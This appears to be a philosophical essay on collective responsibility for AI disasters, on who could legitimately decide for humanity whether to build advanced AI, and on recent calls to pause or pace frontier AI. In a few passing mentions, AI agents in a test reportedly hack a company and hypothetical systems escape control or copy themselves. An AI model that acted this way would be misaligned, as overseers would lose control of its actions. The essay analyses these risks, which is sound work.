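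Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, thought that blame doesn't depend on whether a person's own act made things worse. In one of his cases, two men shoot him at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Given what the other man did, neither made things worse for Parfit. But Parfit claimed that each acted wrongly, because their acts together harmed him. To decide whose acts to count together, he looked for the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. The two gunmen form that group. Parfit would also have lived if the gunmen and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire isn't in the group because the gunmen could have prevented the harm without him.

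Any two of the three companies could have prevented the disaster, so there is no single smallest group. Parfit noticed the same difficulty in a rescue where five people stand on a platform to raise trapped miners, though four would be heavy enough. In a similar case he counted everyone as a member of the group, since what is true of one is true of all. But he added that someone who knows enough people are already helping has no reason to join. If the same holds for harms, Cedar could say that it started only after the other two had finished, when holding back would have achieved nothing. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Moral Mathematics*, objected more generally that Parfit assumed it was easy to get from the total effects of many acts to responsibility for each one.

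Parfit later gave up this approach. In *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) argued that blame belongs only to individuals and depends on what each had reason to believe. On this view, any blame would fall on the people who run the companies. Holding back couldn't have made the disaster more likely, and would have prevented it if one other company had held back too. So each of them should have held back if there was even a slight chance that another company would.

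The chance may be larger than it seems. Alder's choice decides the outcome if exactly one of the other two goes ahead. If each of them is 95% likely to do so, independently of the other, the probability is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%. If the disaster would kill 10,000 people, Alder's decision to train the system adds 950 deaths on average. Parfit's "slightest chance" leaves out the money Alder might lose by holding back, which could be a great deal, but to justify going ahead, that money would have to be worth more than those 950 lives.

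Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, reach a similar verdict without relying on that chance. They agree that responsibility requires causation but test for causation differently. Suppose three walkers find a jogger trapped under a tree trunk that any two of them could lift, and all three lift it. Each is a cause of the rescue because she is a necessary member of a pair that could have lifted the trunk. Similarly, Alder is a necessary member of the pair Alder and Birch, which would have been enough to cause the disaster. Alder therefore helped to cause it, as did the other two companies.

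On their account, a person is responsible for an outcome if she helped to cause it, chose freely, and had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. She meets the last condition if she could reasonably have avoided *being a cause*, even if she couldn't have prevented the outcome. They describe two snipers who both shoot the same victim. The first couldn't have saved the victim, because the second was certain to fire, but he could have avoided contributing to the death, just as Alder could have avoided contributing to the disaster.

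Responsibility depends partly on whether someone had a reasonable alternative. A driver who gives up his car at gunpoint isn't responsible if the thief then uses it to rob a bank. A company might have a similar excuse if its government threatened to imprison its staff unless they trained the system. A company that would only have lost customers doesn't have that excuse, because losing customers is less serious than being shot.

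Parfit's later view and Braham and van Hees's differ if Alder was certain that both its rivals would go ahead. Parfit would then look at Alder's motives, while Braham and van Hees would still hold it responsible. But companies can rarely be that certain when they decide, so on either view all three are probably at fault.

Each of the three companies is to blame for the whole risk it knowingly took, not just a third of it. If two gunmen together kill one man, each is guilty of murder. Parfit imagines a thousand torturers who used to have one victim each. Now each torturer presses a button that adds an imperceptible amount of pain to each of the thousand victims, and together the presses make each victim suffer as much as before. He thinks each torturer acts just as wrongly as he used to. The companies are less guilty than the torturers because they only risked the harm.

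### Accomplices

Christopher Kutz makes blame depend on taking part. In the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, thousands of airmen took part, and no ordinary crew member made a difference to the firestorm. Kutz argues in *Complicitous Accountability* (2010) that each of them is still accountable for what they did together, because each intended to take part. According to Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, such a person owes, among other things, regret, remembrance of what happened and an examination of his own conduct. An airman who said he didn't care, because the same number would have died without him, would be missing something.

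Kutz's principle fits the staff of Alder well. An engineer who made its training runs faster can't escape responsibility by pointing out that a colleague would have done the same work. But the principle is a poor fit for the relation between Alder and Birch. The airmen were on one mission, whereas rival developers don't share an intention to build AI, so Alder's staff are taking part only in Alder's project. The principle would apply across companies if they had, for example, agreed to hide test results from regulators.

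Suppliers and investors are even further removed from the harm. The legal philosopher John Gardner thinks that accomplices make a difference through what they lead the main wrongdoers to do. A firm that sells Alder its chips may make the training possible, and so contributes to whatever Alder does with them. Kutz (2007) replies that the wrong would often have happened without the accomplice's help. If three other firms were waiting to sell Alder the same chips, Gardner would have to find some other difference that the seller made, while Kutz would only ask whether the seller meant to contribute to Alder's project or was simply selling chips to anyone who paid.

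### When nobody is responsible

Some responsibility gaps are real. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018), describe two friends who arrange to meet but forget to say where. One goes to Grand Central Station and the other to Café Central. Neither had a better choice, and neither is responsible for the missed meeting, though one could blame both for forgetting. Two AI companies might similarly promise to warn each other in an emergency without agreeing on a channel, and each might then watch the wrong one.

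A gap in responsibility can also arise when everyone has good reason to believe something false. If all three companies had relied on a safety test that the best experts trusted, and the test had a flaw nobody could have been expected to find, nobody might be to blame for the disaster. Companies that had published warnings about that danger could hardly use this excuse.

Braham and van Hees prove that, unless one person has all the power, a group can't both rule out such gaps in responsibility and make everyone who is responsible answer for the same things. In their example, a committee appoints Ben, a voting theorist. A member who voted for Alice, another voting theorist, is responsible for the choice of a voting theorist but not for the choice of a man. After the power cut, one company might similarly have to answer for building the system, a second for letting thieves copy it, and a third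 for connecting the copy to the grid. Braham and van Hees would rather divide responsibility in this way than let harms occur for which nobody answers. But this makes it harder for victims to work out which company to accuse of what.

### Many hands inside one company

The same difficulty occurs within a company. One team chooses the training data, another tests the model, a manager shortens the tests and an executive approves the release. Thompson (1980) calls this the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say which of them is responsible.

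People often respond by blaming whoever is in charge, or by blaming everyone. Thompson thinks both responses distort responsibility, and that it is better to ask what each official caused and chose. The executive may have relied on a report that the manager had softened. The testers may have objected in writing, while the people who chose the data may not have known how the company would use the model. Examining each person's role takes longer than dismissing the chief executive, but it can show that she and others deserved dismissal.

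Pettit argues that sometimes no member of a group is to blame, and only the group itself can be. His example is a committee caught in the discursive dilemma, whose majority votes can commit it to something every member opposes. If a company's release committee approved a dangerous system in this way, each member could truthfully say that she had been against it. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, describes a similar case, in which employees feel wronged by a pay cut but can't find any person responsible for it.

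Braham and van Hees answer that the members could have voted against the system on every question, whatever they believed about each one. That seems reasonable when people vote on what they want, but it is less reasonable for safety experts, whose job is to report what they believe. Duijf and Van De Putte examine whether responsibility gaps can occur even if members are free to vote untruthfully.

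Pettit has a further reason for blaming the company. If nobody could blame it, people could arrange their work so that the company did harm for their benefit while each stayed innocent. To hold a group responsible, Pettit and List require that it face a grave matter, know that what it does is wrong, and control what it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article expresses doubt that they have explained how a group could have this control. For an AI release, though, a fairly practical test is whether the system would have stayed offline if the board had said no.

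Blaming the company doesn't clear its staff. A company that pays large bonuses for early releases makes it likely that some manager will release a system too soon. The manager is still to blame for releasing it to get a bonus, even though the company is to blame for offering one.

### "If we did not build it, someone else would"

People who build AI often defend themselves by saying that someone else would build it if they didn't. This may be right about the effects, but only if the replacement is likely enough and dangerous enough. Suppose that a system has a 5% chance of causing a disaster if Alder builds it and an 8% chance if the less careful Birch does. If Alder withdraws, Birch is 90% likely to take its place, so the chance of disaster is 7.2% and Alder makes the world safer by building. Withdrawing would be safer if Birch were less than 62.5% likely to take Alder's place.

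This assumes that Alder's system would *replace* Birch's. If Birch will build its system regardless, and the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 8% if Alder withdraws and 12.6% if it doesn't. The real industry looks more like this second case, since several companies sell competing systems. A careful company might still reduce the risk by sharing safety methods or showing governments what is possible, but withdrawing could also help by delaying a system that someone else would eventually build.

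Even when the excuse is right about an act's effects, it doesn't settle whether the person is to blame. The first sniper can't defend himself by citing the second sniper's shot. But Parfit describes a case where something like this excuse works. X has tricked someone into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save another person's life, but only by doing something that will kill the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Parfit thinks Y should do it and X is the real murderer.

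A developer that says the race is already lost, and that it builds AI only to limit the damage, is claiming to be in Y's position. But Y's excuse depends on X, and X has no excuse. If Alder, Birch and Cedar all say they are only making the best of what the others have done, each is describing the other two as X. They can all be right only if somebody else started the race and none of them can now affect it. A company that could still slow the others down by stopping, bargaining or asking for a law is not in Y's position.

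The companies' responsibility also depends on the fact that they foresaw the risk and said so. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Such warnings do some good because they give governments and the public a chance to act, and a company that keeps quiet about a danger is worse than one that announces it. But announcing a danger doesn't give a company permission to impose it on others, just as a driver who warns the street that his brakes are failing still may not drive down it. If harm follows, the warning will be evidence that the company knew of the risk.

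The excuse is even weaker as a reason not to repair the harm. Suppose Alder was certain that Birch would have caused the same power cut, and that this makes Alder less to blame. Alder still sold the system and kept the money. The families could reasonably ask it for compensation, just as the neighbour can ask for a new pane without proving that the parents did anything wrong.

### Is humanity responsible?

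After an AI disaster, someone will probably say that humanity has only itself to blame. People already talk this way about the climate. Many scientists use the word *Anthropocene*, from the Greek for "human being", for a period in which human activity has changed the whole planet.

Andreas Malm and Alf Hornborg, in *The geology of mankind?* (2014), criticise the word "Anthropocene" for hiding who did what. They point out that a small number of British factory owners chose steam power and most people had no say in it. By their figures, the richest 7% of people were producing half of all carbon dioxide emissions in the early twenty-first century, while the poorest 45% produced 7%. They also argue that blaming the species makes climate change look like a result of human nature, when it came from particular economic arrangements that people could change.

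Their criticism applies more strongly to AI because control over it is more concentrated. Hundreds of millions of people drive cars and heat their homes with fossil fuels, but only a few companies train frontier systems. Saying "humanity built it" would make the dentist in Lima as responsible as the head of a laboratory. It would also mean that if humanity owed compensation for the power cut, the families of the dead would be among those who had to pay.

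Blaming people for belonging to a group can lead to revenge on the innocent. Haksar, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recalls that during the partition of India, Hindus and Muslims took revenge on people who had done nothing, because they shared a religion with people who had. Revenge on humanity as a whole is unlikely, but the reasoning is equally bad when people blame "tech workers" or "the Chinese" for harm from AI.

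Virginia Held thinks that strangers can be to blame for failing to organise themselves when they could have prevented a harm. This is plausible for the train passengers in her example, but it is hard to extend to humanity as a whole, because most of the world's eight billion people know little about what AI laboratories are doing and have no comparable way to intervene. The people who knew and could have helped to organise a response may well be to blame, but they are a small part of humanity.

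Malm and Hornborg's criticism has a limit, though. An account that blamed only a few executives would also leave people out, such as the voters who preferred cheap services to strict rules, or the pension funds that bought the shares. And the word "humanity" is misleading only when it is used to say who is responsible. It is the right word for who is in danger, since a system that escaped control could harm people everywhere.

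### Young's model

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young wrote about harms that no particular person seems to have caused. Her *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) begins with Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. She can't find anywhere affordable near her work, so she buys a car in order to live further away. That leaves her without enough money for a deposit, and she faces homelessness. The landlord, the agent and her employer may all have treated her decently and kept to the law.

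Young thinks that blaming any one contributor would be unfair and would leave the housing market as it was. She proposes that everyone whose actions help keep such a system going shares a responsibility to work with others to change it. This responsibility is forward-looking and doesn't imply guilt. What someone should do, and how much, depends on their power over the system, how much they benefit from it, their interest in changing it, and whether they belong to a group that can already act.

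AI could put people in Sandy's position without a dramatic disaster. A translator might lose her clients over two years as thousands of firms each sensibly switch to a cheaper tool. If companies foresaw a power cut, blaming them is also appropriate, but that still leaves open what everyone else should do. The table takes power and benefit from Young's list and adds knowledge, because people can't be expected to act on dangers they can't know about.

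| | Power over AI development | Benefit | Knowledge of the risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Great, though each watches its rivals | Revenue, and perhaps a lasting lead | The most, from their own tests |
| Investors | Great for the few who fund the largest projects | Profits, with losses limited to what they put in | Some, mainly from what companies disclose |
| Governments | Enough in the United States and China to stop most frontier work, much less elsewhere | Growth, taxes and military strength | Growing, but dependent on the companies |
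| Researchers | Slight alone, considerable together | High pay and prestige | Detailed about their own work |
| Users | Slight unless they organise | Convenience and cheaper services | Usually little |

The companies rank high on every measure, so they have the most to do and the most to answer for. Governments have more power than knowledge, which gives them reason to start by demanding access to the companies' tests. Researchers have more power than it may seem. One who resigns alone may change nothing, but when OpenAI's staff collectively threatened to leave in November 2023, they helped bring back Sam Altman as chief executive.

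Users' responsibility is the hardest to assess. Parfit imagines a thousand people who each pour a pint of water into a cart for a thousand thirsty men. Each pint gives each man only a thousandth of a pint more, but Parfit thinks it would be a mistake to conclude that adding a pint doesn't matter. A subscription similarly adds a small amount to an AI company's income. But Parfit's argument concerns people who know what they are bringing about together, and someone who pays for AI help with her tax return usually doesn't know whether her money goes to a safety team or a larger training run. On Young's view she isn't guilty of anything, but she could still join other customers in asking where the money goes.

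Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's book, objects that Young excuses people too easily. If a person has a responsibility to help change something and does nothing, she eventually deserves blame. Nussbaum seems right, and her point matters more for people with power. A minister who reads a credible warning about AI today may have done nothing wrong so far. If he ignores it and the power grid fails five years later, the families affected will be entitled to ask him why he didn't act.

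## Deciding in humanity's name

People who can't act for themselves can sometimes act through someone else. A two-year-old can sell a house she has inherited if a guardian signs the papers for her. Perhaps humanity could likewise decide to build advanced AI, or not to, if some person or body had the authority to decide for it. People have claimed to act for humanity before. In 1969 the crew of Apollo 11 left a plaque on the Moon that reads "We came in peace for all mankind". No one had consulted the rest of humanity, but this hardly mattered because the plaque didn't commit anyone to anything.

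### Rosa, Omar and Mrs Lind

Forty households live in a block of flats. Rosa writes to the newspaper that "we residents" are tired of the street noise. Omar clears the gutters every autumn so the roof won't leak. Mrs Lind, whom the residents elected to manage the building, signs a contract for a new lift.

Rosa *speaks for* the residents, Omar *acts in their interest*, and Mrs Lind has their *authority*. Only Mrs Lind can commit every household to paying a share of the price of a lift, even if she chooses a bad one. Omar couldn't sign that contract, however well he looked after the roof, and Rosa may be wrong about what her neighbours think of the noise.

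Mrs Lind has this power because the residents gave it to her, but only for certain purposes. She can buy a lift but can't sell their furniture. They also have a known procedure, so anyone who doubts the contract can check whether the annual meeting approved it. Finally, the residents treat the result as theirs. Someone who voted against the lift still pays her share, and when she complains, she says that "we" bought the wrong one. If most residents ignored the bills, Mrs Lind would have very little authority, even though she kept her title.

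### Hobbes's multitude

The residents could elect Mrs Lind because they already had an association with rules for electing people. Humanity has no such association, so it is hard to see how it could authorise anyone. Hobbes dealt with this problem in *Leviathan* (1651). He thought that a multitude, an unorganised crowd, becomes one "person" when each of its members authorises the same representative. The unity of the representative, "not the unity of the represented", makes the multitude one.

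On this view a group doesn't have to be organised before it authorises someone, because its members each authorise that person individually. But they all have to choose the same representative, and people rarely agree on one. Hobbes therefore let the majority choose, and argued that anyone who had joined the meeting had tacitly agreed to accept the result. Those who stayed away also had to submit, or remain in a state of war in which the others could justly destroy them. That threat gives them a strong reason to obey, but it is hard to call their submission authorisation.

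Nearly all of humanity has taken no part in deciding whether to build advanced AI. One way to address this is to rely on groups that people already belong to, such as states. Another is to ask for approval afterwards. If Omar finds water pouring through the ceiling at midnight and hires a plumber for the whole block, the residents can approve the bill the following week. Landemore points out in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women. Later generations corrected those constitutions instead of declaring them void.

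Approval afterwards means something only if people could still refuse it. The residents could leave Omar to pay the plumber himself, but nobody could undo the creation of a superintelligence that had escaped its makers' control. A pause is easier to reject later, because the laboratories could resume work, but it can also do irreversible harm if people die during it of diseases that AI would have cured.

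### Company leaders

In September 2026, Amodei called for a slower pace, which much of the public also wants. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), who studies politics and the internet, objects to leaving the decision to him. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere and agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei isn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public.

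Karpf's main example is Amodei's promise to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, much as government supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the law requires banks to admit them and the government can impose huge fines. An evaluator who sat beside Anthropic's engineers and earned a fifth of their pay would eventually apply for a job there. He thinks the arrangement would be more like the one between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and its accountants at Arthur Andersen. In his newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says he would rather have governments make AI companies liable when their products hack websites, so that the companies would slow down to avoid being fined out of existence.

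This is mostly a doubt about whether Amodei can act in the public's interest. Even if he could, he would be in Omar's position, not Mrs Lind's. Lovely (2026) makes this further objection in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, arguing that nobody voted to build machines that could replace human workers, and that when companies consult the public, they ask how to adjust the machines, not whether to build them. In 2023, for example, Anthropic and a non-profit organisation asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for its model Claude. Landemore reports that a model trained on those principles was less biased in some areas. The public can evidently help improve a product, but Anthropic still decided what to ask and how to use the answers.

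The best answer to Karpf starts from how slowly governments act. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares legislators to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. In the several years Congress can take to act, he writes, AI can go from an amusing toy to something that transforms the world. If only governments may slow AI down, nobody may do so until they act.

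A company also doesn't need humanity's permission to slow itself down, so Karpf's objection is no reason for Anthropic to carry on at full speed. It is, however, a good reason to distrust company leaders who design rules for everyone else, including competitors who never agreed to them. Amodei wants governments to make outside evaluation compulsory, and Karpf notes that the rules Anthropic favours also tend to favour Anthropic. That is grounds for suspicion, but a company may still be right to lobby for a rule that benefits it.

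In a television interview that Lovely quotes, Amodei suggested "some kind of joint governance" by a combination of elected governments, rather than giving companies the last word, and added that this would take years. Lovely replies that Amodei also thinks extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year. On that timetable, companies would make the decision before governments had authority over it.

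### States and treaties

Governments can already bind millions of people who disagree with them. A state that joins a treaty has to comply with it, and can pass laws that its companies have to obey. States that stay out generally owe nothing under the treaty.

If the United States and China agreed to halt frontier AI, they could stop nearly all of it, but only about a fifth of the world's people live in the two countries. Many of those people have given their government little authority to decide for them, since Chinese citizens can't vote theirs out of office. A treaty between the two countries could therefore stop frontier AI without coming close to having humanity's authority.

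How much this matters depends on what the two governments agree to do. Two states hardly need Nigeria's permission to give up something dangerous of their own. But if they also stop Nigeria from buying advanced chips, or build a superintelligence together and let it manage the world's economy, Nigerians could fairly ask who gave Washington and Beijing the right to decide for them.

Treaties also depend on governments honoring their predecessors' promises. The United States has joined the Paris climate agreement twice and left it twice. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments were discussing a much more modest step than a halt. According to Channel Africa's *UN Chief calls for AI curbs, end to wars* (2026), the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

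### The United Nations

Nearly every state belongs to the United Nations, so it leaves out far fewer people. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how the UN has prepared for AI. Its Secretary-General, António Guterres, convened an advisory body in 2023, and in 2024 all 193 members promised to cooperate more. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess the evidence and a Global Dialogue in which countries try to reach agreement. The panel may inform governments but not prescribe policies, and neither body can order a laboratory to stop anything.

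World leaders talked about AI for much of their annual meeting in September 2026, which Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) summarises:

- On Monday, the scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", after AI agents in an OpenAI test had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. On the same day 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control.
- On Tuesday, Guterres called for "responsible pacing". The presidents of France and Finland pressed for stronger controls, while Trump rejected any international scheme for governing AI.
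- On Wednesday, Altman, Amodei and the head of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council and asked for international cooperation and common standards for testing models.

Guterres also complained of an "extraordinary transfer of power" from governments to a few companies and individuals, as Lederer (2026) reports in *UN chief says power has polarized the world*. China's president, Xi Jinping, and the leaders of India, Germany and South Africa were not there.

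If anybody has the job of speaking for humanity, it is the Secretary-General. He is more like Rosa than Mrs Lind, though, because he can tell the world what it ought to do but can't sign anything on its behalf. The 22 countries could commit themselves, but they are only about a ninth of the UN's members. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), governments and companies don't even agree on who should set the safeguards.

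Even a vote of all the UN's members would not be a vote of humanity, because the General Assembly represents states, and it represents people only as well as their governments do. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) quotes Annalena Baerbock, then the Assembly's president, as saying that the choice of the next Secretary-General would show whether the UN "truly represents the more than eight billion people we serve". Tuvalu, with about ten thousand people, has one vote in the Assembly, the same as India, with more than 1.4 billion. The less populous half of the members together contain well under a tenth of the world's people.

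### What people tell pollsters

One could also ask people directly. Besides the American polls that Hendrix collected, several 2025 surveys asked about slowing or banning AI. Gallup and the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre runs, surveyed Americans, and YouGov surveyed Britons for the campaign group ControlAI. The Pew Research Center asked a more general question in 25 countries.

| Survey | People asked | Subject | Result |
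|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 3,128 American adults | Keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% in favour, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 American adults | Whether anyone should develop "superhuman" AI | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never; 5% favoured fast development without regulation |
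| YouGov | 2,344 British adults | Outlawing "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% in favour |
| Pew | Adults in 25 countries | Whether the growing use of AI makes them more concerned or more excited | In the median country, 34% were more concerned, 16% more excited, and 42% equally both |

Two of these surveys come from organisations that campaign for limits on AI, and the phrase "smarter-than-human" may alarm people who have never thought about the subject. But Gallup found even stronger support for safety rules. The Pew results suggest that American opinion doesn't represent the world's. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% of South Koreans.

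Even an accurate poll isn't a decision. If a poll the day before an election shows that 64% of voters prefer the challenger, she will probably win, but the poll doesn't entitle her to take office. The people who answered it were describing their opinions and could change them overnight. An election has a date, a fixed list of candidates, and officials who must act on the result.

The Future of Life Institute's 64% also includes people who want different things. Someone who wants to wait for proof of safety might support building superhuman AI next year if it passed a convincing test, while someone who answered "never" would not. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, notes that polls can do little to settle who should regulate AI. Pew found that a median of 53% trusted the European Union to do it. The medians were lower for the United States (37%) and China (27%), the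 two governments best able to stop frontier AI.

### A citizens' assembly for the world

In a citizens' assembly, people chosen by lot hear from experts, discuss a question together and make recommendations. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) proposed using such assemblies for AI. According to Democracy Without Borders, Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas also suggested replacing or supplementing OpenAI's board with a worldwide citizens' assembly.

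In August 2026 Landemore published a plan with three stages, each slower and more thorough than the one before:

1. *Consultation.* AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do, what it should never do, and who should govern it. AI models turn the answers into a first draft within months, and show where regions disagree.
2. *Online discussion.* People discuss the draft with each other in real time, with AI systems as facilitators, and correct it.
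3. *Assemblies.* Countries hold local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible. A global assembly, ideally convened by the UN, then approves, changes or replaces the draft.

No court could enforce the result. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate but campaigners and other governments can cite against them. Countries that refused to take part might also lose access to chips or joint research. A month later, Landemore and Tang gave the assembly another task, which was to tell rivals who don't trust each other whether the others were slowing down.

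Landemore admits that the first stage would have limited legitimacy. It would reach only chatbot users, a minority of humanity, and the models might distort what they said. She cites an *Economist* investigation that compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models often showed more extreme values than the average person. The companies would also be running a consultation about how much power they should have. Karpf's doubts about evaluators who depend on Anthropic apply here too, which is why Landemore wants the UN to make sure the companies don't end up owning the process.

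People from very different countries can deliberate together. In 2022 Meta brought nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries into small online groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality. The European Union has held ten panels with about 2,000 randomly chosen citizens in total, according to *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*. In 2021 a Global Assembly of 100 people, chosen by lot from around the world, spent weeks discussing the climate online. They presented a declaration at that year's UN climate conference in Glasgow calling for the destruction of ecosystems to become a crime, but the governments there were free to ignore it. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes work on another global assembly, which was also to start with the climate.

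What happens to an assembly's recommendations depends on the institutions around it. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion, parliament called a referendum, and in 2018 about two thirds of voters agreed. The voters had the authority to change the constitution, so the assembly didn't need it. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a citizens' convention on the climate "without filter", but then dropped or weakened many of them. A global assembly would have no world parliament or electorate to turn to, so its recommendations would go to the same governments and companies as before.

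Selecting members by lot doesn't give them authority either. It makes the assembly resemble humanity, but nobody has chosen the members to act for humanity. The resemblance is also rough. An assembly of 100 has one member for every 82 million people, so a country of nine million has only about a one-in-ten chance of having a member. With 1,000 members, its chance rises to about two in three. Defendants don't choose their juries, but a jury has authority because the law gives it a task. Someone with authority would have to give a global assembly its task, so Hobbes's problem remains.

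Even an assembly with a clear mandate would suit some questions better than others. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* recommends assemblies for working out what people value and how much risk they will accept, but not for diagnosing urgent technical incidents. An assembly could spend a year deciding what chance of disaster would be too high, but engineers would need a much faster response if an AI agent started copying itself.

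The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* makes the broader criticism that researchers concentrate too much on random selection and deliberation, and should look instead at lasting publics and how they shape what people do together. A party or a trade union can remember a broken promise and punish it at the next election, but an assembly's members disperse when it ends. This is a serious weakness in a body meant to monitor for years whether laboratories keep to a slower pace. A permanent assembly with changing members would reduce this weakness, though people would also have to care enough about the assembly to protest when a government ignored it.

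### People who vote no, and people who can't vote

Suppose all these problems were solved and the whole world could vote. A resident who votes against the lift can be required to pay for it partly because she can try to replace Mrs Lind next year, or move out. If 60% of people voted to accept a 5% chance of human extinction in return for faster medical progress, more than three billion others would face the same risk. They couldn't move away from it, and if humanity went extinct, there would be no later vote to reverse the decision.

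If such a risk needs everyone's consent, people dying of a disease that AI might cure could argue that a pause does too, since it would also impose something irreversible on them. Giving every person a veto over both would leave no permissible choice. The two cases differ in scale, because extinction would kill everyone, including the sick people the technology was meant to help. But someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a million will not find this difference decisive.

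Constitutions often protect minorities by requiring more than a simple majority for major changes. With AI, people would first have to agree on what counts as the change. Suppose 60% of the world wants to stop developing advanced AI and 40% wants to continue. Development continues if stopping requires a two-thirds majority, but stops if continuing requires one. Whoever writes the rule therefore largely decides the outcome.

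People who haven't been born can't authorise anything under any rule. Guterres described the climate crisis as "one generation consuming the future of the next", and a disaster caused by AI could consume much more of it. Future people can still have someone to look after their interests, as the two-year-old with the house does. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who advises public bodies on the long-term effects of what they do. But the commissioner's authority comes from living legislators, and the commissioner has to judge what future people would want without being able to ask them. They might be glad that we developed AI quickly and cured their diseases, or that we waited and avoided a disaster that would have prevented them from being born.

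A guardian who isn't sure what a child will want can at least avoid selling the house before she is old enough to decide. Children born in 2026 will be able to vote in most countries by 2044. They could then choose to keep or repeal a limit on AI that their parents had agreed to, but they may have no such choice about a superintelligence that nobody can switch off.

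## What calls for a pause ask, and of whom

Since 2023 several groups have publicly called for limits on AI, usually for the sake of everyone AI affects. But a limit works only if particular companies and governments keep to it, so it matters whom each group asks to act and for how long, who would check compliance, and who would answer for a breach. The groups also ask for different measures. A *pause* is a temporary stop, a *moratorium* is an agreed or imposed ban that lasts for a set time or until a condition is met, and *pacing* involves no stop.

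### Six texts

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't pause quickly. But nobody was responsible for checking whether the laboratories paused, and the laboratories hadn't promised to do so. No leading laboratory paused. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced a new AI company of his own less than four months later.

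The institute's statement of October 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and ..." and strong public support. The signatories, who range from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Prince Harry, don't say who should impose the ban. They presumably mean governments, to which Miotti (2026) addresses a similar demand in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. It is less clear who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. If nine in ten AI researchers thought superintelligence was safe but Hinton didn't, people could reasonably disagree about whether the ban should end.

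*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, makes only one request, that the United States support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. It seeks the "option to buy time" and doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Some of the signatories could already slow their own companies, including Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. Their explanation is that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

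Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposed three steps towards a slower pace. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others did. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei thinks governments could most easily agree to ban narrow uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He thinks testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit for AI that improves itself harder still.

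An agreement among rival companies to slow production may conflict with competition law because it can look like a cartel. Amodei therefore wants government support for such an agreement. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Both can be right, because competition law may restrict a joint limit on training, but a company can let in evaluators without consulting its rivals.

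The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six company leaders signed on 29 September, is the only one of the six texts in which several companies promise something. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that each company should set up:

1. controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
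2. an internal team that checks whether these controls work
3. an outside auditor or evaluator who also checks them
4. an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the others and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They could do all of this without slowing down.

In November, Amodei turned to legislators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five kinds of rule for frontier companies: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a rule for pacing the frontier. Parekh (2026) explains in the newsletter post *AI* that the pacing rule would bar a company from training or releasing a model beyond certain thresholds without matching gains in safety and security. The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days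 before using a much more capable model to help build later ones.

| | Who speaks | Who should act | What they should do | For how long | Who checks | Who answers for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
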